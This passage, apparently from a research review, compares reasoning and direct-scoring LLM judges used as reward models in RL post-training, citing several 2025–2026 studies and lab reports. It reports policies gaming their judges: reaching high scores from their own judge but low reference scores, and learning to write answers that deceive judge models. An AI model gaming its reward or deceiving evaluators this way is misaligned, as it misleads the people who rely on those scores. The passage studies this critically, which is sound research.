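Accuracy can mislead partly because errors differ in their effect on the policy. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ) with the correct label and −log σ(−βΔ) with the wrong one. The gradients of the two losses differ by β∇Δ, so the damage from a wrong verdict depends on the stories involved. Scattered errors may largely cancel out, but if a judge makes the same number of errors and they all favour melodramatic endings, they add up and the policy learns to write melodrama. Raychev and colleagues give the gradient argument as a possible explanation but didn't measure how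 much it contributes.

These results are weak evidence against written reasoning in general. The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, and the reference is itself a single-token Qwen3 model, which may share preferences with the smaller single-token judges. When a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the single-token runs about half the time (42 of 80 cases). A high rating also doesn't guarantee good writing. With 4B judges and a 4B policy, 94% of the stories from the best single-token stage began with the same line. The study doesn't compare either kind of judge with a scalar reward model.

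### A reference judge that reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference, which reasons before it scores an answer from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 judges on its scores. Some judges learned to output a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the reference's reasoning and then trained with GRPO. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges on general requests.

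When judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually scored well with its own judge and badly with the reference judge. Larger judges delayed the drop in reference scores but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising. But the policies got these scores largely by learning to write answers that deceive judge models, so the scores are not evidence that the answers improved.

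Agreement on fixed data again did not predict the outcome of policy training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference, the 8B reasoning judge scored 89.3. A 14B judge that scored answers immediately, using grading criteria written by the reference, reached 89.7, but the policies trained with it still received low scores from the reference.

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by GRPO alone, without first imitating the reference. Policies trained against these judges failed in the same way as those trained against judges without reasoning. The creative-writing study also trained its reasoning judges by GRPO alone, which may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. The references probably explain some of it too. The judges that did better in each study worked in the same way as its reference, without reasoning in the creative-writing study and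 with reasoning in Liu and colleagues' study. I'd want human ratings of the final answers before concluding anything about either format.

### Laboratory reports

Some developers use generative reward models to train their policies, but their reports offer little evidence about this choice. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge for reinforcement learning. It states that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and reduce the risk that a policy exploits its reward, but it cites other groups' work for this.

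*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on the CompassMax-V3-Thinking model, compares its generative reward model with an earlier 8B scalar model built on Skywork V2. The generative model scored 83.8% on a benchmark where the scalar model scored 64.3%. Some pairs in the benchmark are about equal in quality, and the generative model can call these a tie, while a scalar model needs a threshold to do so. The comparison covers only the accuracy of the two reward models, not the results of training a policy against each.
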